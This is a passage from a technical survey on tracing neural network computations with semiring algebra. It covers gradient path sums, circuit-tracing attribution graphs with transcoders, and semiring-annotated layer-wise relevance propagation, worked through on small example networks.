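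The system can hide or reveal the inside of a step, so a user can view a whole layer, or the whole network, as one box. Hiding more makes the record less detailed. If the whole network is one box, the record shows only that the output depends on every input.

A provenance graph can handle deletions by removing a node when everything leading into it has been removed or, for joint use, when anything leading into it has. A black-box node therefore remains as long as one of its inputs does, but its stored value may be out of date. If we delete x₁, the node for h₂ remains and holds the value 0 until the system calls ReLU again and gets 1.

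### Softmax, layer normalisation and smooth activations

Transformers add two operations that ReLU networks do not need, division and the exponential function. Suppose an attention head reads two positions with tokens p and q. The exponentials of their scores are 3 and 1, and their values are 4 and 8. Softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the output is

(p⊗12 + q⊗8) / (p⊗3 + q⊗1) = 20/4 = 5.

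Deleting the first position correctly gives 8/1 = 8. But like the fractions in *PrIU*, (12p + 8q)/(3p + q) is not a polynomial, since 3p + q does not divide 12p + 8q. Tracking the numerator and denominator separately would keep the calculation exact, as the quotient does in max-plus, as long as the scores don't depend on the tokens.

In a transformer they do, because the scores come from traced vectors. The exponential of an annotated value p⊗s is the infinite series

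1 + p⊗s + p²⊗s²/2 + p³⊗s³/6 + …

Cutting the series short can cause a large error. For a score of 5, the exponential is about 148.4, but the terms up to the fifth power add up to only 91.4. Setting p = 0 in the series leaves 1, so the position still receives some attention. Removing it completely requires a score of −∞, the zero of the max-plus semiring.

If a presence-only token p can only be 0 or 1, the series is unnecessary because the exponential of ps is 1 + p(eˢ − 1). The exponential of a score with contributions from n inputs is then a product of n such factors, which is compact if left unexpanded. The division that follows generally requires listing all 2ⁿ selections of inputs.

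*Layer normalisation*, the rescaling step in most transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. (Real models also add a small constant and learned weights.) The vector (3, 1) has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Replacing the 3 with 0 gives (0, 1), which becomes (−1, 1). For two entries, the result depends only on which is larger, so this step involves a comparison much like the one in ReLU. If p and q label the 3 and the 1, keeping the standard deviation fixed at 1 gives (3p − q)/2 for the first entry. Removing the 3 by setting p to 0 and q to 1 then predicts −0.5, but rerunning the step gives −1.

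Smooth activations have no gate that switches, but they are not polynomials either. For some of them, even an infinite power series converges only over a limited range of inputs. The series for the hyperbolic tangent around 0 converges only for inputs with an absolute value below about 1.57, so it cannot be used for a unit with a pre-activation of 2. A series around the observed pre-activation converges near that value, but a deletion may move the pre-activation far from it.

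Practical tracing methods usually keep only the linear part of such an approximation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, replaces every nonlinear function in a language model with a linear one that matches it on one input. Freezing the gates in the running network is one such replacement, and it underestimates the output without x₁ by 2.

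## Tracing gradients along paths with other semirings

Many tools for examining networks use the gradient and accept the error of a linear approximation. A gradient is also a sum over paths, so other semirings can combine the same paths differently. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) uses such semirings to find the strongest path from an input to the output and to measure how widely the gradient spreads over paths.

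### Backpropagation as a path sum

Training software represents a network as a *computation graph*. Each node holds one number, computed from earlier nodes by a simple operation. Each connection from a node u to a node v has a *local derivative*, the rate at which v changes when u changes slightly and v's other inputs stay the same. For a weighted sum, the local derivative is the weight. For ReLU, it is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

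To get the gradient of the output with respect to a node, multiply the local derivatives along each path from that node to the output, then add up the products. In the running network with ReLU, inputs of x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4 switch both hidden units on and give an output of 24. Treating each hidden unit as one node, the paths are:

| Input | Path through h₁ | Path through h₂ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
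| x₁ | 1 · 2 = 2 | −1 · 2 = −2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 · 2 = 4 | 1 · 2 = 2 | 6 |

With the earlier inputs of 3 and 1, h₂ is off, so its paths contribute 0 and the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 4, the contributions under frozen gates.

Listing every path is impractical in a large network. *Backpropagation* avoids this by starting at the output and working backwards. Suppose u feeds v with local derivative w, and two paths with products a and b lead from v to the output. The paths from u through v contribute wa + wb, which equals w(a + b) because multiplication distributes over addition. The sum a + b is the gradient at v, which the algorithm has already computed. Each connection therefore needs one multiplication and one addition, however many paths use it, so the running time grows linearly with the number of connections. The earlier network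 with 100 million routes needs about 30,000 multiplications.

### Changing the two operations

This shortcut relies only on the semiring laws, so it works for any addition ⊕ and multiplication ⊗ that obey them. The algorithm of Du and colleagues has three steps:

1. Run the network forwards and compute the local derivatives with ordinary calculus.
2. Give the output node the semiring's "one" and every other node its "zero".
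3. Visit the nodes from the output back to the inputs. For each node v and each node u that feeds it, replace B[u] with B[u] ⊕ (d ⊗ B[v]), where B[u] and B[v] are the values stored at the two nodes and d is the local derivative from u to v.

At the end, B[u] combines all the paths from u to the output. A language model represents each input word as a vector that spans many nodes, so the word's score is the values of those nodes combined with ⊕.

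Each semiring needs its own backward pass, because a real-valued gradient cannot be converted into another semiring's result afterwards. The gradient of 0 for x₁, for example, does not show that x₁ has two paths with products 2 and −2. Earlier researchers looked for strong paths by listing paths individually. According to Du and colleagues, that approach covered 40,000 paths in a two-layer language model, but a larger model required an approximation that could miss the strong paths.

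### The strongest path

The *max-product gradient* uses the larger of two numbers as ⊕ and ordinary multiplication as ⊗. It gives the highest path product, which is 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂ in the table above. If each node also records which connection supplied its highest value, following these records recovers the path with that product.

Du and colleagues define this semiring over all real numbers, with −∞ as its zero. But max and multiplication do not form a semiring over this set, because max does not distribute over multiplication by a negative number. For example, −1·max(2, 3) is −3, while max(−2, −3) is −2. A node that kept only the 3 would therefore pass back −3 across a connection with local derivative −1, although the highest product is −2. −∞ also does not behave like a zero, since multiplying it by −1 gives ∞.

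The paper's Appendix A describes an implementation that avoids the error. Each node stores both its highest and its lowest path product, and multiplying by a negative local derivative turns the lowest into the highest and vice versa. In the example, the node stores 3 and 2. Multiplying by −1 gives −3 and −2, and the algorithm correctly returns −2 as the highest.

This repair yields a semiring whose elements are intervals, each running from the lowest path product to the highest. Adding two intervals gives the smallest interval that covers both, and multiplying them gives the range of all products of their members. Multiplication distributes over this addition because the highest and lowest products occur at endpoints. The additive identity is the empty interval, and the multiplicative identity is the interval that contains only 1. Taking absolute values, a variant Du and colleagues mention,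 would also work, but it would find the path with the largest effect in either direction.

### How widely the gradient spreads

The *entropy gradient* measures whether a few paths carry most of the gradient or many paths share it. If g(p) is the product along path p, and Z is the sum of |g(p)| over all paths, then path p has the share |g(p)|/Z. The entropy is

H = −Σ (|g(p)|/Z) · log(|g(p)|/Z).

It is 0 when one path carries everything and highest when all paths have equal shares.

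To compute this without listing paths, Du and colleagues use the *expectation semiring*, which the computational linguist Jason Eisner introduced. Its elements are pairs of numbers:

⟨a, b⟩ ⊕ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨a + c, b + d⟩

⟨a, b⟩ ⊗ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩

Each local derivative w becomes the pair ⟨|w|, −|w| log |w|⟩. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the product of such pairs along a path has the same form. The backward pass therefore ends with ⟨Z, S⟩, where S is the sum of −|g(p)| log |g(p)| over all paths, and the entropy is log Z + S/Z.

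With logarithms to base 2, a derivative of 2 becomes ⟨2, −2⟩ and a derivative of 1 becomes ⟨1, 0⟩. For x₂, the path through h₁ gives ⟨2, −2⟩ ⊗ ⟨2, −2⟩ = ⟨4, −8⟩, and the path through h₂ gives ⟨1, 0⟩ ⊗ ⟨2, −2⟩ = ⟨2, −2⟩. Their sum is ⟨6, −10⟩, so the entropy is log₂ 6 − 10/6, or about 0.92 bits.

### The 2023 experiments

Du and colleagues first tested the max-product gradient on a task where they knew what to expect. They trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads to decide whether the first number in a list of ten appears again. A head compares the query of one position with the keys of others, so the first number should matter mainly through its query and the later numbers through their keys. The strongest paths followed this pattern, and the highest values passed through the keys of the repeated number.

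The researchers then applied the method to a six-layer version of BERT, an early language model from Google. The model had to fill in a missing verb that agrees with its subject. After "albums produced by this band", for example, the correct verb is "have", although the nearest noun, "band", is singular. They traced the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms in 670 such sentences. For the subject, the strongest path mostly bypassed attention in the earlier layers, but in the last layer it went entirely through attention, with 76% of the gradient passing through the keys. Misleading nouns like "band" showed a similar pattern with smaller values. For words in general, the strongest path mostly bypassed attention in every layer.

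These results fit what one would expect of attention, but neither experiment removed a component to see whether the output changed. The BERT result is also harder to judge than the first, because nobody knew in advance which parts of the model mattered.

The researchers predicted that harder tasks would spread the gradient over more paths, which would raise its entropy. They trained the same two-layer architecture on a range of synthetic tasks and measured each task's difficulty by training on growing portions of the data and adding up the loss. Instead, entropy tended to fall as difficulty rose among tasks with two possible answers. Among tasks that involved counting 1s, it first fell and then rose. In BERT, sentences with more misleading nouns had about the same entropy as other sentences of similar length.

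Entropy rose with sentence length and with the number of hidden units. Both add paths, so these results may reflect the size of the graph more than what the model does with it.

Later papers apply the algebra to other kinds of computation. *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (2023) points out that the pairs above follow the rules of *dual numbers*, written a + bε with ε² = 0. If the second number in each pair is the derivative of the first, ad + bc is the product rule of calculus, so dual numbers can also compute derivatives. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025) uses the same multiplication rule for calculations that add up the weights of a logical formula's solutions. It treats gradients, second derivatives and conditional entropy as one operation in different semirings, and gives a backpropagation algorithm for a broad class of them. *Fast and General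 Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods* (2026) computes gradients for finite-state automata, which process sequences step by step, in semirings that include the tropical one. These calculations already consist of semiring operations, so they avoid the problem that ReLU causes.

### Splitting a unit in two

Path measures also depend on how a network divides its work between units. Suppose we replace h₁ with two copies that have the same incoming weights as before, but an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 2. Together the copies contribute 2h₁, so the network computes the same function and has the same gradient. For inputs of 3 and 4, the paths change as follows:

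| Input and network | Path products | Gradient | Top path | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, original | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| x₁, split | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| x₂, original | 4, 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.92 |
| x₂, split | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.58 |

Splitting h₁ into two copies halves the product along the top path and raises the entropy. With three copies, each path from x₂ through a copy of h₁ would have a product of 4/3, so the strongest path would run through h₂ instead. The same problem affects comparisons between parts of a transformer. A part that carries a large gradient along many weak paths can rank below one that carries a smaller gradient along a single strong path.

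### Gradients and the four requirements

Semiring backpropagation satisfies composition, because each connection has a fixed rule for updating the values. It also satisfies substitution if the tokens mark connections. If the connections from x₁ to h₁ and h₂ have tokens e₁ and e₂, and those from h₁ and h₂ to y have tokens e₃ and e₄, the paths from x₁ to y give the polynomial e₁e₃ + e₂e₄. Replacing the tokens with real numbers, intervals or pairs gives the corresponding version of the gradient. No terms have cancelled in the polynomial yet, so starting from it avoids the impossible conversion from real numbers.

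The ordinary gradient also satisfies rewriting for inputs wherever it exists, since it depends only on the function the network computes. The max-product and entropy gradients do not, as the split network shows.

None of the three satisfies deletion, because local derivatives describe small changes around the observed values. For example, a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The gradient is 0 for each input, yet deleting both lowers the output to 0. The top path can also be misleading even when the gradient is right. In the running network with inputs of 3 and 4, x₁ has a gradient of 0 and deleting it leaves the output at 24, but the top path from x₁ has a product of 2.

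### Building a replacement for a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the nonlinear layers of a language model with a substitute that makes the paths between its units linear for a given prompt. They then added up those paths in the ordinary way.

In a transformer's nonlinear layers, or *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons), a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so paths through it are hard to interpret. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate these layers using many more units, called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature outputs its pre-activation if that is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had ten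 million features, about 88 of which were active on an average token.

To study one prompt, they build a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scaling factors from normalisation.
2. Keep these values fixed and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Add constants, called *error nodes*, to make up the difference between the reconstruction and the original output.

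For that prompt, the replacement has exactly the same outputs as the original model. An *attribution graph* shows how the replacement's active features, input tokens and error nodes contribute to the output. The weight of the edge from a feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a path sum over all the linear routes from s to t. Each route passes through attention heads with fixed weights or bypasses them, as in the path expansion of an attention-only transformer. The weights of a feature's incoming edges, plus any constant bias, add up to its pre-activation.

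Path sums are therefore exact for the replacement as long as the same features stay active. If a deletion moves a feature across its threshold, the graph has the same kind of error that freezing the gates causes in the running example.

Attribution graphs can suggest specific experiments. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the original model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

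### Influence scores

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The power Aᵏ adds up the paths with k steps, so B is a path sum over non-negative numbers. Pruning by influence typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

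Because influence ignores signs, it does not predict the effect of a deletion. In the running network with inputs of 3 and 4, x₁ contributes 3 to h₁ and −3 to h₂, while x₂ contributes 8 and 4. The hidden units then contribute 22 and 2 to the output. After taking absolute values and rescaling, x₁ supplies 3/11 of h₁ and 3/7 of h₂, and the hidden units supply 11/12 and 1/12 of the output. The influence of x₁ is

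(11/12)(3/11) + (1/12)(3/7) = 2/7,

or about 29%. But its signed contributions of 6 and −6 cancel, so deleting it has no effect on the output.

Influence depends less than the top path on how a network splits a computation among its units. Splitting h₁ into two copies does not change the influence of either input, because the score adds up the paths through both copies. This is useful in language models, where many features in a graph often have similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into *supernodes*. However, influence does not satisfy rewriting, because a network with a single weight of 6 on x₂ has the same output for these inputs but gives x₁ no influence.

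### How closely the replacement matches the original

The error nodes guarantee a match only on the unmodified prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared the transcoders with the original models in several other ways.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token, without error nodes or fixed attention | Same in about 50% of cases |
| Reconstruction of MLP outputs, 18-layer model | 11.5% error |
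| Reconstruction of MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% error |
| Influence between two features and the effect of ablating the earlier one | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Effects of the same change one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |

Of the last three rows, the reconstruction error describes normal runs, while the correlation and the cosine similarity describe the effects of a change. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two effects have the same direction. The agreement is good enough to suggest which features to test, but it gets worse in later layers, where the sizes of the effects diverge even more than their directions. These tests held the original model's attention weights fixed, so they do not measure how well the graph predicts full ablation. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of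 its original value.

Anthropic made the method available for other models with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, replicated and extended it. Results for newer replacements vary with the model and the test:

- **Next tokens:** *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same most likely token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The 50% in the table comes from a harder test, which included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.
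- **Graphs:** *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the outputs they imitate. Their graphs have a *replacement score* of about 0.8, which means that about 80% of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens and the rest to error nodes.
- **Images:** *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. The resulting pictures kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

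### What fixed attention leaves out

Holding attention weights fixed can hide the most important step in a computation. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A language model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph for such a prompt traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions, where the graph can show that the model copied the letter B but not how it recognised B as the correct answer.

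If normalisation is held fixed, an attention score before softmax is exactly a sum of contributions from pairs of features, as in a bilinear layer, but the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of features. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use these interactions to explain attention patterns and add them to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, also offers graphs from the research group OpenMOSS in which sparse, interpretable units replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Even after the scores are explained, the softmax step still has to be traced.

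### Same output, different mechanism

A replacement can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When 5% of the training data was a single input vector, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this vector and reproduced it.

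Such a feature could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to each of the first three outputs. If no other feature contributes to those outputs for the repeated vector, all three are 1, as in the original network. But deleting x₁ then makes all three 0, while in the original network it would change only the first. Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match the original network's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

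Cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers, can also hide real intermediate steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders for individual layers gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and is harmless if the later features only amplify the same information. But in a small logical network whose workings were known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that a cross-layer transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. The training objective encourages this because it penalizes an active feature only slightly more for writing to more layers.

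*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for similar differences in 13 openly available transcoders. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaced was only about 0.3. Features that closely matched individual neurons accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The comparison concerns small changes rather than deletions, but a linear trace should describe small changes best.

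The features also depended on the random initialization. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each on the same layer, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. The same language model can therefore have different attribution graphs depending on which transcoder replaces its MLPs, so these graphs do not meet the rewriting requirement.

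The original neurons are an alternative basis that requires no transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces gradients through them and finds that they give as sparse a description as learned features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were better at isolating specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. Even when the original neurons are used, the linear approximation of each neuron can still fail after a deletion.

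## Relevance propagation with semiring annotations

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides a network's output among the neurons and inputs that produced it, which a gradient does not do. Like backpropagation, its backward pass uses only multiplication and addition, so another semiring can replace the real numbers. *Extending Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks using Semiring Annotations* (Groudiev, Saha and Maniu, 2025) makes this substitution and is the most direct transfer of provenance semirings to neural networks so far.

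### Dividing an output among its inputs

Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin and the University of Oslo introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The method gives every neuron a number called its *relevance*. The output neuron's relevance equals its value. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their shares of its pre-activation, and each of those neurons adds up what it receives.

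In the running example, with ReLU and inputs of 3 and 1, the output of 10 comes entirely from h₁, so h₁ receives a relevance of 10 and h₂ receives 0. The pre-activation of h₁ is 5, of which x₁ supplies 3 and x₂ supplies 2, so x₁ receives three fifths of the relevance, or 6, and x₂ receives 4. The total relevance stays at 10 in every layer, a property called *conservation*.

Freezing the gates gave the same contributions, 6 and 4. The two methods agree for any ReLU network under this basic rule. If an active neuron's relevance is its output times some factor c, then an input that contributes z to that output receives z·c, which is also what the gradient calculation gives. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) calls the equivalence well known. A bias counts as another input and keeps the relevance it receives. If h₁ had a bias of 5, the bias would keep half of the relevance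 and the two inputs would share the other half.

Shares can be negative or larger than 1. With inputs of 3 and 4, the value of h₂ is −3 + 4 = 1, so the shares are −3 and 4. With x₂ = 3.01, they would be −300 and 301. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) warns that the basic rule gives noisy results in deep networks and recommends it only for simple functions, such as those in the top few layers. One alternative adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance when contributions nearly cancel. Another, the αβ-rule, divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, and its simplest setting ignores the negative ones.

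The choice of rule changes the relevance scores even in the running example's network. With inputs of 3 and 4 and an initial relevance of 1, the basic rule gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while the positive-only rule gives 0.25 and 0.75.

### From real shares to semiring elements

Groudiev and colleagues keep the shares but convert each one into an element of a semiring before using it. Let z(i, j) be the contribution of neuron i to the pre-activation of neuron j, meaning i's activation times the connecting weight. The message that j sends back to i is

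R(i ← j) = Θ( z(i, j) / Σₖ z(k, j) ) ⊗ R(j),

and the relevance of i is the ⊕-sum of the messages it receives. Here ⊕ and ⊗ are the semiring's addition and multiplication. Θ is the *annotation function*, which turns a real share into a semiring element. The output neuron for the class under study starts with the semiring's "one" and the other outputs start with its "zero", so the real version gives fractions of the output.

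| Semiring | Annotation function |
|---|---|
| Real | The share itself |
| Boolean | True if the share is at least θ, otherwise false |
| Counting | 1 if the share is at least θ, otherwise 0 |
| Viterbi | Absolute contribution divided by the largest absolute contribution to the same neuron |

The user sets the threshold θ. The Viterbi function's result depends on the other shares as well as the one it converts. For instance, it converts a share of 0.4 to 2/3 when the only other share is 0.6, but to 1 when there are two other shares of 0.3.

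For inputs of 3 and 1, the only active path from each input runs through h₁, which supplies all of the output. The results therefore depend on the shares of 0.6 and 0.4 within h₁. The Viterbi version divides the contributions, 3 and 2, by the larger one. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for inputs of 3 and 4, which activate both hidden units. Each cell gives the relevance of x₁ and then of x₂.

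| Version | Inputs 3 and 1 | Inputs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 1 |
| Viterbi | 1, 2/3 | 3/8, 1 |
| Boolean, θ = 0.5 | true, false | false, true |
| Counting, θ = 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Boolean, θ = 10⁻⁹ | true, true | true, true |
| Counting, θ = 10⁻⁹ | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

The versions treat negative contributions differently. For inputs of 3 and 4, x₁ receives relevance of 0.25 through h₁ and −0.25 through h₂, and these cancel in the real version. The Boolean and counting versions discard the negative share, and the Viterbi version ignores its sign. At the low threshold, these three versions therefore give x₁ some relevance, although deleting x₁ leaves the output at 24.

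### Which versions conserve relevance

Groudiev and colleagues sought messages that conserve relevance at every neuron, so that the ⊕-sum of the messages a neuron sends equals its own relevance. They describe their solution as approximate, and prove that the messages combine to the neuron's relevance multiplied by the ⊕-sum of its converted shares. Conservation is therefore guaranteed when the ⊕-sum of the shares is the semiring's "one".

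The real version meets this condition when the pre-activation isn't zero, because the shares then add up to 1. The Viterbi version meets it because the largest contributor always gets 1 and ⊕ takes the maximum.

In the counting version, the sum is the number of shares that reach the threshold θ. With inputs of 3 and 1 and θ = 10⁻⁹, the output starts with a relevance of 1, but the inputs have a total relevance of 2. In a wide layer, total relevance can grow by a factor of hundreds.

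The Boolean version conserves relevance if at least one share reaches the threshold. Since the shares of n inputs add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/n, so any threshold up to 1/n guarantees conservation. Higher thresholds can fail. In the running example, h₁ is relevant at θ = 0.7 but neither of its inputs is. Boolean conservation means only that every relevant neuron has at least one relevant input.

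### What carries over from provenance theory

In a database, the truth value and the count of an answer come from the same provenance polynomial, so they always agree. Relevance scores are not linked to truth values or counts in this way, because there is no homomorphism from the real numbers to the Boolean, counting or Viterbi semiring. Thresholding, for example, does not preserve addition, since two shares of 0.3 each fall below a threshold of 0.5 but their sum exceeds it.

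Groudiev and colleagues apply the threshold at every connection, so the Boolean map is not simply the real-valued map with a threshold applied. Suppose one input is the only contributor to three hidden units, and each unit contributes a third of the output. The input's real-valued relevance is 1, but at θ = 0.5 its Boolean relevance is false because each third is below the threshold. If an input's only path to the output has two connections, each with a share of 0.6, its real-valued relevance is 0.36, but its Boolean relevance is true.

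If every connection has a token, all four versions evaluate the same path polynomial, such as e₁e₃ + e₂e₄ for x₁. But this polynomial describes only how the network is connected, and Groudiev and colleagues point out that its structure is the same for every run of a model. All the information about a particular image enters through Θ, which converts the shares differently for each semiring.

Non-negative shares would allow a closer transfer, because non-negative numbers can be converted into truth values. Under the positive-only rule, a Boolean version without a threshold would therefore mark exactly the inputs with positive real relevance. However, x₁ would still count as relevant for inputs of 3 and 4, even though deleting it has no effect.

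None of the versions meets the deletion requirement. With inputs of 3 and 1, deleting either input lowers the output by 4, but the real version gives them different relevance and the Boolean version at θ = 0.5 marks x₂ as irrelevant. Deleting an input also changes the shares of the remaining inputs, whereas deleting a database tuple does not change the annotations of the other source tuples. Without x₁, for example, x₂ supplies the whole output, and its relevance in the real version rises from 0.4 to 1.

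The real version satisfies rewriting in ReLU networks because of its link with the gradient, but the other versions do not. For inputs of 3 and 1, splitting h₁ into three copies, each with a third of the outgoing weight, raises both counts at the low threshold from 1 to 3. At θ = 0.5, neither input is still relevant, because each copy supplies only a third of the output. The Viterbi version changes only with more copies. For inputs of 3 and 4, twelve copies raise the relevance of x₁ from 3/8 to 3/4, because h₂ then makes the largest single contribution to the output.

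### Handwritten digits

Groudiev and colleagues first tested the four versions on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network was fully connected, with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs. For an image of a 0, the real version highlighted the white strokes of the digit.

The Boolean version at θ = 10⁻⁹ highlighted large areas of the image and lost the differences in strength between pixels. At this low threshold, a pixel is relevant if it has at least one path to the output along which every share is positive and not vanishingly small. The researchers attribute the large areas to the number of paths, which they give as 784 × 300 × 100 = 23,520,000 from one pixel to the output for class 0. That figure is the total for all 784 pixels, and a single pixel has 300 × 100 = 30,000 paths.

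In the counting version, the highest score at the same threshold was 2,098, so by the corrected figure only about 7% of even that pixel's paths passed. The counting map looked much like the Boolean one, which the researchers attribute to pixels having roughly similar numbers of relevant paths. The Viterbi map had more contrast than the map for the real semiring.

They also combined the Boolean maps of many images with "and" and "or" to find the pixels that matter for a whole class. The resulting mask for the digit 0 was a ring around the centre. A second test used images with two digits, one above the other, where only the upper digit determined the label. The combined mask covered only the upper part of the image.

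The two-digit test is the most convincing of the visual results because the researchers knew in advance which region should matter. However, it was an easy case because the boundary between relevant and irrelevant pixels was fixed. The researchers note that if an object can appear anywhere, the mask will cover the entire image. They suggest applying masks to deeper layers, whose responses depend less on position.

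### A photograph of a castle

The second network was VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The researchers compared the maps for one photograph of a castle, which also shows a street sign and a street light.

| Version | What it highlighted |
|---|---|
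| Real | The castle's outline, with negative relevance for the sign and the light |
| Boolean | The whole castle, including its centre |
| Counting | Much the same as the real version, but more localised and without the street light |
| Viterbi | A few input pixels that had nothing to do with the castle |

The Viterbi version had already failed at layer 28, close to the output, where relevance covered the whole image and no longer showed where the castle was. Groudiev and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a threshold to limit the spread. The annotation function also helps explain the spread. It divides by the largest contribution, so every neuron passes its full relevance to its strongest input, however small that input's share of the total. If 1,000 inputs contribute equally to a neuron, each receives all of the neuron's relevance, rather than the thousandth it would receive in the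 real version. Over several such layers, relevance can spread across much of the image without weakening.

Groudiev and colleagues prefer the Boolean map in one respect, because a person would probably mark the whole castle rather than its outline. But the network may have relied on the outline. Samek and colleagues argue that an explanation must identify the features the model used, so disturbing those features should harm its prediction. The castle experiment did not include this test, so it shows how the maps differ but not which is most accurate.

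### Pruning as a test of relevance

The pruning experiments come closer to testing deletion. *Pruning* removes neurons to make a network smaller, ideally without making it less accurate. Groudiev and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest relevance first and compared this with a common method that removes the neurons with the smallest weights.

| | MNIST network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to compute relevance | Training images, averaged | One castle image |
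| Images used to measure accuracy | Part of the test set | About 500 other castle images |
| Real and Viterbi relevance | Slightly better than weight size | Worse than weight size |
| Boolean and counting relevance | Much worse than weight size | Trends nearly the reverse of MNIST |

On MNIST, the Boolean and counting scores were probably too coarse to rank neurons well. For VGG-16, the researchers suggest finding better thresholds. That could help the Boolean and counting versions, but the real and Viterbi versions have no threshold, so poor thresholds cannot explain why they also lost their advantage. One possible reason is that the VGG-16 scores came from a single image, and a neuron that is irrelevant to one image of a castle may matter for others. Another is that the basic rule is noisy in deep networks. The experiment changed the network, the data and the way relevance was computed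 all at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Groudiev and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only image classification, and neither network is state of the art. They leave recurrent networks, transformers and methods for choosing thresholds to future work. Maps of deep layers are hard to read because the value at each position is a sum over as many as 512 channels. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of connections, but their implementation would be too slow for most applications.

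### Other ways to combine relevance along paths

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) uses max and multiplication to find the path with the largest relevance in a graph neural network. It multiplies ordinary LRP shares, without the Viterbi version's division by the largest share. Because taking a maximum does not work with negative factors, the algorithm first finds the path with the largest absolute relevance, then the next largest, and continues until it has enough positive paths. For a version of LRP that favours positive weights, more than half of the top paths were positive.

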